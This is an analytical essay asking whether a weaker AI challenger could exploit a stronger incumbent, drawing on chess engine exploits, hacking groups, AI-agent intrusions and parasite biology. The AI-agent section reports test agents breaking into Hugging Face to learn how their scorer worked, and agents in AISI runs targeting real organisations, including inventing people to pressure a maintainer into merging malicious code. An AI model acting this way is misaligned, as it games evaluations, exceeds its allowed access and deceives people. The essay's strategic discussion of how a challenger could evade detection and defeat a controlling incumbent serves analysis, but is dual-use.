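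The clearest exploit came in 2008, when the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of the time, in a game with three minutes for each player. According to Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura let Rybka advance its pawns until they blocked the whole board, then gave up both his rooks for pieces that are normally worth less. Rooks need open lines, so they were almost useless here.

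Rybka evaluated its position as winning but couldn't break through. In chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. To avoid the draw, Rybka pushed a pawn, a serious mistake. It was also running out of time, and Nakamura broke through and won after 271 moves. As with KataGo and the ring, the program gave up a safe result because it overestimated its position.

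Copeland, who watched such games live, remembers that Nakamura and other masters found these methods by trial and error, and that Rybka kept repeating its mistakes because it could not learn from them. The victories are good evidence that Rybka had an exploitable flaw, but weaker evidence that a less skilled challenger could exploit it, because the people who did were among the best fast chess players in the world.

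### Whether the old methods still work

Nakamura has done much worse against a recent engine. The Spectator's *Man and machine*, a 2025 chess column, reports that he lost 14–2 in fast games to a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero. The engine started every game without one of its knights, normally a decisive handicap. Its developers had tuned it for such games, so the score doesn't measure how well the ordinary version resists anti-computer play.

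Engines still misjudge blocked positions. According to a column in The Spectator Australia, Leela gave up its queen to reach a fortress in an April 2025 game against Stockfish, the other leading engine. In a fortress, the weaker side can hold out because the stronger side has no way in. Stockfish had rated the position as an almost certain win, although the column says people can easily see why the fortress holds. Stockfish played on, but the game was a draw after 132 moves.

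Because of its mistake, Stockfish drew a game it could have won, but it went on to win the match. Rybka had lost because it took a risk to avoid a draw. A player who can only build a fortress will draw unless the engine makes a second mistake like Rybka's.

Small errors in chess often don't change the result, because a player can be somewhat worse and still draw. In *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match*, a discussion on a chess programming forum, Ajedrecista (2025) describes 100 fast games between Leela and Stockfish without prepared openings. They drew 99, and Stockfish lost the other by running out of time. The frequency of draws makes it hard for a challenger to win, but the match provides little evidence about hidden flaws, since neither engine had trained to exploit the other.

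Stockfish's developers say that version 18, released in 2026, recognises fortresses and stalemates much better than earlier versions. They also say it is stronger than any human, even on old hardware. On the fastest machines it examines more than 500 million positions a second. Nobody seems to have documented a person repeatedly beating a current version at full strength with blocked positions or any other anti-computer method.

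### The missing attacker

People may be poorly suited to finding such flaws. A program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo discovered the ring attack, and chess has had few comparable tests. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess attacker, but it beat only an early version of AlphaZero. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a trained attacker that beats Stockfish or Leela at full strength.

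Researchers have also looked for errors by checking whether an engine's evaluations contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested Leela on 400,000 positions from recorded games, for example by comparing its evaluations of a position and its mirror image. It also generated 200,000 artificial positions without pawns and compared Leela's evaluations after rotating or reflecting the board. Such checks can find contradictions even when nobody knows the correct evaluation. To exploit one, an attacker must also steer a real game into that position and win from there.

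Leela's search can correct some of its network's errors. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles that the network gets wrong in its final layer although an earlier layer favours the right move. The winning move is often a sacrifice, which conflicts with the cautious play the network has learned. With enough search, Leela found the right moves, whereas KataGo could go wrong in the ring positions even with a billion visits. This is only limited evidence in favour of chess engines, because no attacker chose the puzzles to defeat Leela's search, while the longest ring traps were in effect chosen to defeat KataGo's.

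*Search-contempt* (2025) describes a search method that takes advantage of an opponent's inaccuracies, and says that modern engines still regularly make inaccurate moves in complicated positions. It proposes training an engine on games played this way, which could fill gaps in its experience and make it harder to attack. However, an attacker might use the same kind of search to find those gaps.

Stockfish's developers now train its networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated. Because Stockfish doesn't learn only from its own play, it may avoid some of the blind spots of self-play. But it could also inherit Leela's mistakes, and an attacker who found a flaw in one engine might then be able to use it against both.

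KataGo also had an excellent record before anyone trained a successful attacker against it. Until someone makes a similar effort against a leading chess engine, the lack of known exploits is only modest evidence that none exist.

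## Small criminal groups that broke into large companies

Few people have tried to train an attacker against a leading chess engine, but criminals attack large companies constantly. Some of those who got in were teenagers working from home. In the game experiments, the attacker was behind only in skill. These hackers were skilled, and their disadvantage was mostly that their targets had far more money and staff and could call the police.

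### Twitter, Lapsus$ and Transport for London

In July 2020, a 17-year-old and several accomplices took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Apple and others. New York's Department of Financial Services found that the hackers began by phoning Twitter employees and pretending to offer technical help (CNN, 2020). They then posted messages promising to double any bitcoin people sent. Twitter quickly recognised the attack and took the messages down (The Regulatory Review, *Social Media's Cybersecurity Shortcomings*, 2021).

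Dark Reading's *Twitter Hack Analysis Drives Calls for Greater Security Regulation* describes Twitter as a $37 billion company at the time. The hackers could briefly post as a presidential candidate and some of the world's largest companies, and they used this access for a simple fraud. They made just over $118,000, according to The Hill's *Twitter lacked adequate cybersecurity protection ahead of July hacks, regulator says*, and the money came from the public, not from Twitter. By October 2020, Florida prosecutors had charged a 17-year-old as an adult, and federal prosecutors had charged two other people.

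Lapsus$ was a loose group with eight to ten known members, some of them under 18, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, examined the group in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). In 2021 and 2022, Lapsus$ attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies. It copied 37 gigabytes of source code from one technology company and published it. An attack on Brazil's health ministry deleted the country's Covid-19 vaccination records. Members also joined victims' emergency calls, and during one call they took over a shared screen and deleted files while the victim watched.

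Lapsus$ was less successful at making money. It often demanded payment and then failed to follow up. The FBI found no evidence that anyone had paid, although other experts told the Board that some victims had. In at least one case, hackers boasted about their access before they had finished copying the data, and the company cut them off.

In March 2022, London police arrested seven people in connection with Lapsus$. Within a week, the group announced that it was back and posted more stolen data. It went quiet after September 2022, when police made another arrest. The FBI thinks the arrests were the likely reason, but the Cyber Safety Review Board could not rule out that members had joined other groups.

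At least one member, Thalha Jubair, carried on after being convicted of hacking the chipmaker Nvidia with Lapsus$. In August 2024, Jubair, then 18, and Owen Flowers, then 17, broke into Transport for London (TfL), the city's public transport authority. Geo News' *'Scattered Spider' hackers jailed for London transport cyberattack* (2026) reports that they worked up to 16 hours a day, Jubair from his parents' flat and Flowers from his grandmother's home.

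The two hackers had access to Transport for London (TfL) systems for four days. The Hacker News' *Two Scattered Spider Hackers Get 5.5 Years Each* (2026) says the attack left 148 systems unusable and all 27,000 employees had to reset their passwords in person. Repairs took six months. Trains and ordinary buses kept running, but TfL's booking service for disabled passengers went down. The prosecutor said the pair could have shut TfL down completely and stopped only because TfL disconnected its own systems.

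Police arrested Flowers three days after the intrusion ended, while he was attacking two American healthcare organisations. In July 2026, a judge sentenced both men to five and a half years in prison.

### Casinos, shops and a carmaker

Britain's National Crime Agency calls Jubair and Flowers leading members of Scattered Spider, a loose network of mostly English-speaking hackers. But prosecutors described the name as a label for a pattern of behaviour more than for a defined group, so it is hard to say how many people took part in any one attack, or how much help they had.

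ReadWrite's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced after hack linked to MGM* attributes two casino intrusions in September 2023 to the same network of hackers. At MGM Resorts, room keys, slot machines and payment systems stopped working. The hackers reportedly stole customer data from Caesars Entertainment.

In April 2025, hackers attacked the British retailers Marks & Spencer (M&S) and Co-op with ransomware, software that makes files unusable so that the attacker can demand money to restore them. According to ITPro's *Financial impact of cyber attacks on UK retailers laid bare*, M&S stopped selling online and Co-op shut down parts of its computer systems to limit the damage. Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a ‘Category 2 cyber hurricane’, say UK experts* attributes the attacks to Scattered Spider and DragonForce, another criminal operation.

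The August 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) did the most damage, stopping production for about five weeks, but the attackers may not have been weak. A collective calling itself Scattered Lapsus Hunters claimed responsibility, and TechRadar's *It would be better to have a framework* attributes the attack to the group.

Later reporting contradicts it. *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues) cites five people familiar with the investigation who said a group of Russian hackers was responsible. The hackers never asked for money, and some experts had never seen the encryption method in their ransomware. Investigators had not yet determined whether the Russian government had ordered or approved the attack. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that experts also pointed to the timing and to the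 attackers' efforts to hide their identity.

The five people spoke anonymously, and their account may also turn out to be wrong. If it is right, a group that can write unusual ransomware, perhaps with a government behind it, is a poor example of a weak attacker. The JLR case is still evidence of how much harm an intrusion can do to a large company.

The estimated costs varied widely:

| Target | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers |
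|---|---|---|
| Transport for London, 2024 | £39 million | TfL's losses, recovery costs and lost income |
| M&S and Co-op, 2025 | £270–440 million | The two retailers, their franchisees and their suppliers |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | JLR, its suppliers, its dealers and other British businesses |

The TfL figure is the sum of the £29 million and £10 million given in Infosecurity Magazine's *"Selfish Bravado" Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed*. The other two estimates come from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, which the insurance industry set up. CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* reports the estimate for the retailers.

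The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) estimated that the JLR breach cost £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. It published the estimate while JLR was still restarting production, so the figure depends on assumptions about how quickly the company would recover. Goldman and colleagues put the cost to JLR itself at about $350 million.

### How well defended the targets were

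Official reviews found that many of the companies breached by Lapsus$ and similar groups lacked basic protections, although the Cyber Safety Review Board says the groups broke into some of the best-defended companies in the world. These cases are therefore not strong evidence that even careful organisations keep serious flaws.

Moyo (2020), in *Twitter lambasted for lax security after ‘embarrassing’ hack*, reports that the New York regulator concluded Twitter's protections were inadequate. At the time of the attack, the company had no chief information security officer, the executive who normally runs a company's defences.

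The Board found similar gaps among the companies it studied. Many confirmed employees' identities with codes sent by text message, although criminals had been hijacking phone numbers for years. Some had left contractors out of their security planning, even those with access to sensitive systems. Criminals could also buy stolen login details. According to the Board, a few thousand dollars was enough to start a low-skill attack that could work against a well-defended organisation.

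Lapsus$ mostly used other people's tools and well-known weaknesses in staff procedures, suppliers and login systems. It did not rely on flaws unknown to the security industry. The ring attack on KataGo, by contrast, used a flaw that had gone unnoticed through an enormous amount of practice. The company cases are therefore better evidence of how long a large organisation can leave known flaws unrepaired than of whether flaws can stay hidden in a system despite great effort to remove them.

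Companies with several layers of protection did much better. The Board reports that they either repelled the attacks completely or recovered quickly, with little long-term effect on their business. An incumbent that took the same precautions might resist attackers like these.

Some known weaknesses are difficult to remove, however, because they are part of a useful service. A phone company has to help customers who have lost both their phone and their identity documents, and a criminal can pretend to be one of them. A company's help desk has the same problem, since part of its job is to let in employees who can't log in normally. The Board says that stronger login methods exist but that many organisations find them hard to adopt because they are inconvenient.

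This may be why deception kept working. The hackers who attacked TfL in 2024 also began by deceiving people, four years after the Twitter attack and a year after the Board's warnings. They needed several attempts to get past one login check. LeMagIT's *Deux « Scattered Spider » britanniques condamnés à de la prison* reports that TfL had rehearsed its response to cyberattacks shortly beforehand, and that its quick reaction probably limited the damage.

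If an AI incumbent consisted of many separate systems, it would presumably need a way to restore access to one that had lost its credentials. A challenger could try to impersonate that system, even if the incumbent had no human help desk to deceive.

### The attacks that failed

These cases are famous because the attackers got in. The Board says that Lapsus$ sometimes failed but gives no number. Companies have little reason to announce attacks they stopped, and many do not report successful ones either. The Board chose which victims to approach from those that had already disclosed an attack, and some declined to take part.

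Without a count of the failed attacks, nobody can work out how often such attacks succeed. A group that attacks 200 companies with a 5% chance of getting into each will break into about ten. A group that attacks 20 companies with a 50% chance each time will also break into about ten, and news reports about the two groups could look the same.

British prosecutors believe that the group Jubair and Flowers claimed to belong to carried out hundreds of attacks between 2022 and 2025. That is enough to show that its successes were not a few lucky accidents, but we can't tell from this figure how many companies the group tried and failed to enter. Realtid's *Flyttade telefonnummer till egna SIM-kort* describes a campaign in the United States in which Tyler Buchanan and his accomplices broke into at least twelve companies, partly by sending hundreds of fake text messages to employees. Most recipients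 may have ignored the messages, but a single employee's login details could be enough to get in.

Surveys that count only breaches have the same problem. The Board cites an estimate by Verizon, a telecommunications company, that 73% of breaches in the year to October 2022 involved a human element, such as an employee who was deceived. This figure doesn't measure how often deception works, because it leaves out the attempts that companies stopped. It could be 73% even if companies stopped 99% of those attempts.

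Criminals can also choose their victims. In The Hacker News' *Scattered Spider Hacker Gets 10 Years, $13M Restitution* (2025), the security company Flashpoint says that Scattered Spider picks an industry and attacks as many organisations in it as possible within a short time. The hackers can profit even if most of those organisations resist. A challenger has to defeat one particular incumbent, so the relevant comparison is the hackers' chance of breaking into one particular organisation. That chance is probably lower than you would guess from the number of successful attacks.

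### Breaching an organisation and defeating it

The hackers stole data, took money and interrupted business. None of these companies closed because of the attack or came under the hackers' control.

Even at the worst point, the retailers kept most of their customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* reports that average daily spending at M&S fell by 22% while its online shop was closed. At Co-op, spending fell by 11% over the first 30 days. JLR was still in business a year after its attack, although The News International's *Jaguar Land Rover confirms job cuts* (2026) reports that it had begun offering voluntary redundancy. The Times reported that up to 4,000 jobs could be lost and blamed tariffs and falling sales.

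Much of the disruption came from the victims' own attempts to contain the attacks. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) says that the company shut down its own systems. TfL had done the same, and Co-op shut down some of its systems. They accepted a large temporary loss to stop the hackers from going further. By the standard in FAR.AI's essay, which tolerates temporary losses but not permanent damage, most of these attacks harmed their targets without defeating them.

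But most of the hackers weren't trying to destroy their targets. A criminal who wants a ransom needs a victim that can still pay, and the judge in the TfL case thought Jubair and Flowers mainly wanted to show off. That these companies survived is therefore weak evidence that they could have survived an attacker who wanted to ruin them. The National Crime Agency estimated that a complete shutdown of London's transport network could have cost the economy up to £56 billion. No such shutdown happened, so nobody knows whether the pair could have caused one or how long it would have lasted.

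A few attacks were more destructive. Besides the deletion of Brazil's vaccination records, the Board describes hackers wiping out entire sets of servers and data that organisations kept with cloud providers. The JLR attack may also have been meant to cause damage, since no one demanded a ransom. If so, it is the best test of these cases for whether an intrusion can defeat a large company. JLR recovered after losing five weeks of production.

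An incumbent AI might find it harder than JLR did to survive by shutting down its systems. While JLR's computers were off, the law still stopped competitors from taking its factories. An AI that depended on its own systems to stay in power could lose that power while they were off, especially if it had enemies ready to act. A challenger might then need to cause only a short interruption, as long as someone else could take advantage of it.

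### Help for the targets and prison for the hackers

The companies had outside help. The National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, announced within days that it was supporting JLR (NCSC, 2025). Microsoft had been tracking the hackers and told JLR who they were. The National Crime Agency, the FBI and specialists from the security companies Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks also helped. The British government then guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan so that JLR could keep its suppliers in business.

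The help came from organisations that the hackers had not disabled. An intruder who had taken over every computer at JLR would still have faced Microsoft, the police and the Treasury. A misaligned incumbent might get less of this help, because people who wanted it gone would have no reason to rescue it. But if it already controlled the police and the large technology companies, it could use them against a challenger in the same way, perhaps with fewer legal limits.

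Several of the hackers were jailed after their break-ins. Besides the British sentences, an American court gave Noah Urban, a Scattered Spider member aged 20, ten years in prison and ordered him to pay $13 million to victims. Buchanan got six years and was the fifth person jailed in the same case. Flowers made the TfL investigation easier by keeping videos of Jubair moving through TfL's systems, and a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for longer.

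In Help Net Security's *Scattered Spider members jailed over Transport for London hack* (2026), the National Crime Agency says it has severely disrupted the threat from Scattered Spider. Realtid is less optimistic, citing the security company Group-IB, which describes the network as several small groups that share tools and methods but often work independently, so some may continue after the others are in prison. Similarly, an incumbent that caught one challenger would still have to repair the flaw if other challengers already knew how to use it.

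## Intrusions by AI agents and AI-assisted attackers

The two teenagers who broke into Transport for London worked up to 16 hours a day. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself, could do much of that work and might also supply skills that a small group lacks. In some attacks in 2025 and 2026, people used AI to do most of the work. In others, AI agents attacked real organisations without being told to.

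### People who used AI to reach more targets

In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic discovered that a group was using its model Claude to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

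Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting a break-in or deciding which data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, not counting the effort of building the system.

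Anthropic describes this group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, so it was not a weak attacker. Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups could now do something similar was a forecast.

Early in 2026, break-ins by a much less skilled attacker tested that forecast better. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes break-ins at more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A firewall controls the traffic into an organisation's network. Amazon thinks the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical skill. At several organisations, the attacker then copied the network's complete database of login credentials.

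AI wrote the attacker's plans and much of the software, which Amazon says would normally suggest a well-resourced team of developers. But the attacker couldn't adapt when a plan went wrong, and largely failed at anything beyond the simplest methods. In notes on one victim, the attacker described the most important systems as well protected. After such failures, the attacker moved on to easier targets. The successful break-ins were through firewalls that the owners had left reachable from the internet, with weak passwords and no second login check. None of them depended on a flaw in the firewalls' software.

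AI therefore let this attacker reach many more targets but helped little against a well-defended one. A challenger couldn't move on to an easier target, so 600 easy break-ins are weak evidence that it would win. They would be more relevant if the incumbent had thousands of separate systems and had neglected some of them.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Some of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

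OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and copied four private collections of code. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents used at least two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, whereas the firewall attacker and Lapsus$ had mostly relied on well-known weaknesses. The Hugging Face breach is therefore better evidence that a working system can contain hidden flaws that an attacker can find and use within days.

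Some of the agents' attempts failed. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but it never went into use. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells to the public, repeated one of the break-ins on another server, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider access. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and that its published software was clean.

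The attack also didn't improve the agents' test scores. To pass, an agent had to break into some software and retrieve hidden data. Many of the agents' tasks were probably impossible. These agents had worked out what the hidden data should be by other means, but believed that the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained that way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. OpenAI's scorer did not in fact check how an agent had obtained its answer.

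Like most of the criminal hackers, the agents had no reason to ruin Hugging Face, so its survival is weak evidence that a target would survive an attacker that wanted to ruin it.

METR's numbers are estimates. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine. They left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data omitted a small part of the activity. They did not check OpenAI's report, which is the source of the damage figures.

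### A simulated attack with nobody defending

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far AI models can get in attacks on simulated company networks. Its best-known simulation has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

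A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. The longer trend is clearer in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each with different amounts of computation. Each time computation grew by a given factor, performance rose by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

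But these networks had no human defenders or defensive software, and AISI gave the models access at the start. It also didn't penalise them for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI reported that its simulations still lacked these defences.

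Even a modest defence could greatly reduce the success rate of such a long attack. Suppose a model would finish 60% of its attempts if left alone, and defenders have a 5% chance of stopping it at each of the 32 steps. Its chance of getting past the defenders at every step is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so it would finish only about 12% of its attempts. A careful attacker might do better by avoiding the steps most likely to raise an alarm.

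*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes another AISI test, in which several models searched for flaws to repair in a copy of AISI's own research platform. The copy had the same alarm systems as the real platform, and the models started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step way to reach other users' data, at a cost of less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alarm system did not flag any of the agents' activity, but more advanced monitoring identified some of it as unusual. No staff were trying to shut the agents out, so the exercise did not test whether defenders would have reacted in time.

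### Who noticed the attacks

In one case, a person stopped an attack by an AI agent. In late July 2026, AISI was running seven models on simulated networks and had given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that in 10 of the 122 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

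AISI found no resulting harm, but it warns that the difference between failure and success was sometimes small and depended on people being alert. One refusal doesn't show how often this kind of deception would fail, and the Transport for London hackers also needed several attempts.

| Attack | Who noticed | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic, which supplied the AI model | Unknown; Anthropic then took ten days to map the campaign |
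| Firewall break-ins, 2026 | Amazon, an outside company | Unknown; the activity lasted more than five weeks |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Within days |
| Open-source project, July 2026 | The maintainer, and separately AISI's security team | AISI's alarm came on 28 July, up to three days after the agents' activity began |

We know about these four attacks only because someone noticed them, so the record probably makes AI attackers look easier to catch than they are. Amazon found the firewall attacker partly because the attacker had left plans and victims' data on a server that anyone could read. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed.

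Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses AI to sort security signals. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reports that the agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates their last action to 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. The agents did much of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests the first response was slower than it could have been.

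OpenAI took longer to realise what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. One was an alarm on 27 June about agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, after which the staff on duty advised that the test need not be stopped. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Another alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. AISI, by contrast, stopped all its test runs within about an hour of its security team raising the alarm.

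Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign because the attackers used a model that ran on its service. A challenger that ran on its own computers would avoid this kind of detection. But if it had to rent computers from companies the incumbent controlled, the incumbent might be able to watch it in the same way.

### Whether the attackers were weaker than their targets

The AI agents in these cases were good at hacking, unlike the program that beat KataGo with the ring attack, which was bad at Go. Most of the agents ran on some of the most capable models in existence. OpenAI describes the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. On AISI's simulated networks, results improved with newer models and with more computation. The hacking results suggest that a generally weaker AI would also be a worse attacker. They show nothing similar to the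 case of KataGo's attacker, which became worse against a weaker network as it learned to beat a stronger one.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had the use of OpenAI's computers. METR says that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and that those working together reached goals they could not have reached alone. A challenger with too little hardware could not run that many, but it might not need to. OpenAI attributes the main series of break-ins to a single agent, although information shared by other agents helped it. Once one agent had found a way in, others could use it too, including some that ran on a different model. A challenger might similarly be able to use an exploit it could not have found itself.

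Hugging Face may even have been the weaker side. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A defender can therefore get useful help from AI without access to the best model.

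The firewall attacker was the clearest case of a weak attacker, and did badly against good defences. Better open-weight models could help such attackers. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and AISI has since found that the gap has narrowed. It does not know whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in hacking ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

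None of these attacks pitted a weaker AI against a stronger one that was defending itself. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks. If it let a stronger model run those defences against a weaker attacker, the result would be much more direct evidence of the weaker AI's chances.

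## Parasites and hosts

Parasites and their hosts have been adapting to each other for millions of years, while KataGo's developers and the researchers attacking it have had only a few. HIV has nine genes and a human being has about 20,000, yet the virus survives in people by infecting some of the immune cells that coordinate the defence against it. According to *Uncovering the Genomic Basis of Infection Through Co-genomic Sequencing*, parasites infect nearly all forms of life. Complexity therefore doesn't seem to be enough to protect an organism, since the most complex ones should otherwise have escaped parasites by now.

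Parasites may be the most encouraging analogy for a weaker challenger. Hosts have had a very long time to lose their weaknesses, and infections have reduced their number of offspring throughout, yet parasites can still exploit hosts.

### The Red Queen

Hosts stay vulnerable partly because they and their parasites keep evolving in response to each other, which biologists call coevolution. Suppose a host species comes in two types, A and B, and each parasite can infect only one of them. If 80% of the hosts are type A, a parasite that infects type A can infect 80% of the hosts it meets, and one that infects type B only 20%. The type A parasites therefore multiply. Type A hosts then suffer more infections than type B hosts, so type B gradually becomes more common, and a little later so do the parasites that infect it.

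Neither species gets better overall, much like a program that keeps cycling through the same strategies when it learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play. The Red Queen hypothesis is named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. *Escape from the Red Queen* (2011) explains that, under this hypothesis, sexual reproduction gives hosts an advantage because parasites have more trouble adapting to offspring that all have different combinations of genes.

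*Study Reveals 70 Million Years of Host-Parasite Genetic Arms Race* (AZoLifeSciences, 2024) describes University of Basel research which found that the arms race between hosts and parasites can continue without interruption for many millions of years, far longer than biologists had thought. This is good evidence that hosts don't run out of weaknesses, and equally good evidence that a parasite can exploit a weakness for millions of years without wiping out the host species. But biologists can follow such long races only in hosts that survived, so these cases may make parasites look less dangerous than they are.

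### Which side has more to lose

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) discusses what might give one side an advantage. One answer is the life-dinner principle, by which a species under strong selection may evolve faster than an opponent under weak selection. The name comes from a fable by Aesop, in which the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner.

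The life-dinner principle usually favours the parasite over its host. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle*, part of an online text on evolution, explains that a parasite generally dies if it loses to its host, whereas a host that loses generally only has fewer offspring. Selection therefore acts more strongly on the parasite's attack than on the host's defence.

This advantage might not carry over to a challenger, because an incumbent that could lose all its power to an exploit would have as much at stake as the challenger. The incumbent might still neglect a danger it had never met. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, by McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, contrasts the life-dinner principle with the rare-enemy principle, by which a species evolves little defence against an enemy it seldom encounters. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones fits this idea, since self-play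 rarely produced them. Unlike evolution, though, an AI could try to predict new attacks and defend against them in advance.

### Parasites revived from a pond

To observe a Red Queen race directly, researchers need hosts and parasites from different stages of it. Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues found both in the mud of a shallow Belgian pond, as they report in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007). Water fleas leave dormant eggs there, and *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects them, leaves spores. The team cut two cores of mud into layers, each covering about two to four years, and revived both species from them. The oldest layer was up to 39 years old. They then exposed the water fleas from each layer to bacteria from the same layer, the layer below and the layer above.

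On average, bacteria from the same layer as the water fleas infected 65% of them, compared with 55% for bacteria from the earlier layer and 57% for bacteria from the later layer. Same-layer bacteria did better than earlier ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than later ones in 11. The pattern was clear in an experiment with three samples of bacteria from each layer, but the results of a second experiment, with one sample from each layer, varied too much to confirm it.

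The bacteria had apparently adapted to the water fleas of their own time, and lost some of this advantage when the water fleas changed. But bacteria that were one layer out of date still kept about 85% of their success rate. Some attacks on KataGo became almost useless within months, but KataGo's developers had trained the program to resist them, and no one was doing this for the water fleas.

The larger-ring attack on KataGo also worked on older networks, whereas bacteria from later layers were worse at infecting water fleas from earlier layers. Species can lose old abilities as they gain new ones, so hosts and parasites can cycle through the same adaptations. An incumbent that kept every known attack in its training data could avoid some of this forgetting, as KataGo's defender did when it kept beating attackers from earlier rounds.

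### Worms that could not keep up

The water fleas survived their parasite for decades, but Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011) found in *Running with the Red Queen* that an evolving parasite can wipe out a whole population. They studied a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and a bacterium, *Serratia marcescens*, that can kill the worm within 24 hours of being eaten. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which can fertilise themselves or mate with males. Mating with another individual, called outcrossing, produces more varied offspring. But males can't bear young, so a population that produces males grows more slowly.

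The researchers used worms that could only self-fertilise, worms that could only outcross, and ordinary worms that could do either. They kept five populations of each kind without the bacteria, five with a strain that stayed the same, and five with bacteria that could evolve. To make the evolving bacteria deadlier, they bred them only from bacteria recovered from worms that had died within a day. The experiment lasted 30 worm generations.

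| Worms | No bacteria, or a fixed strain | Evolving bacteria | Death rate from the evolving bacteria, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fertilising only | All survived | All five populations extinct within 20 generations | More than tripled in ten generations |
| Ordinary | All survived | All survived | About the same after 30 generations |
| Outcrossing only | All survived | All survived | Lower after 30 generations |

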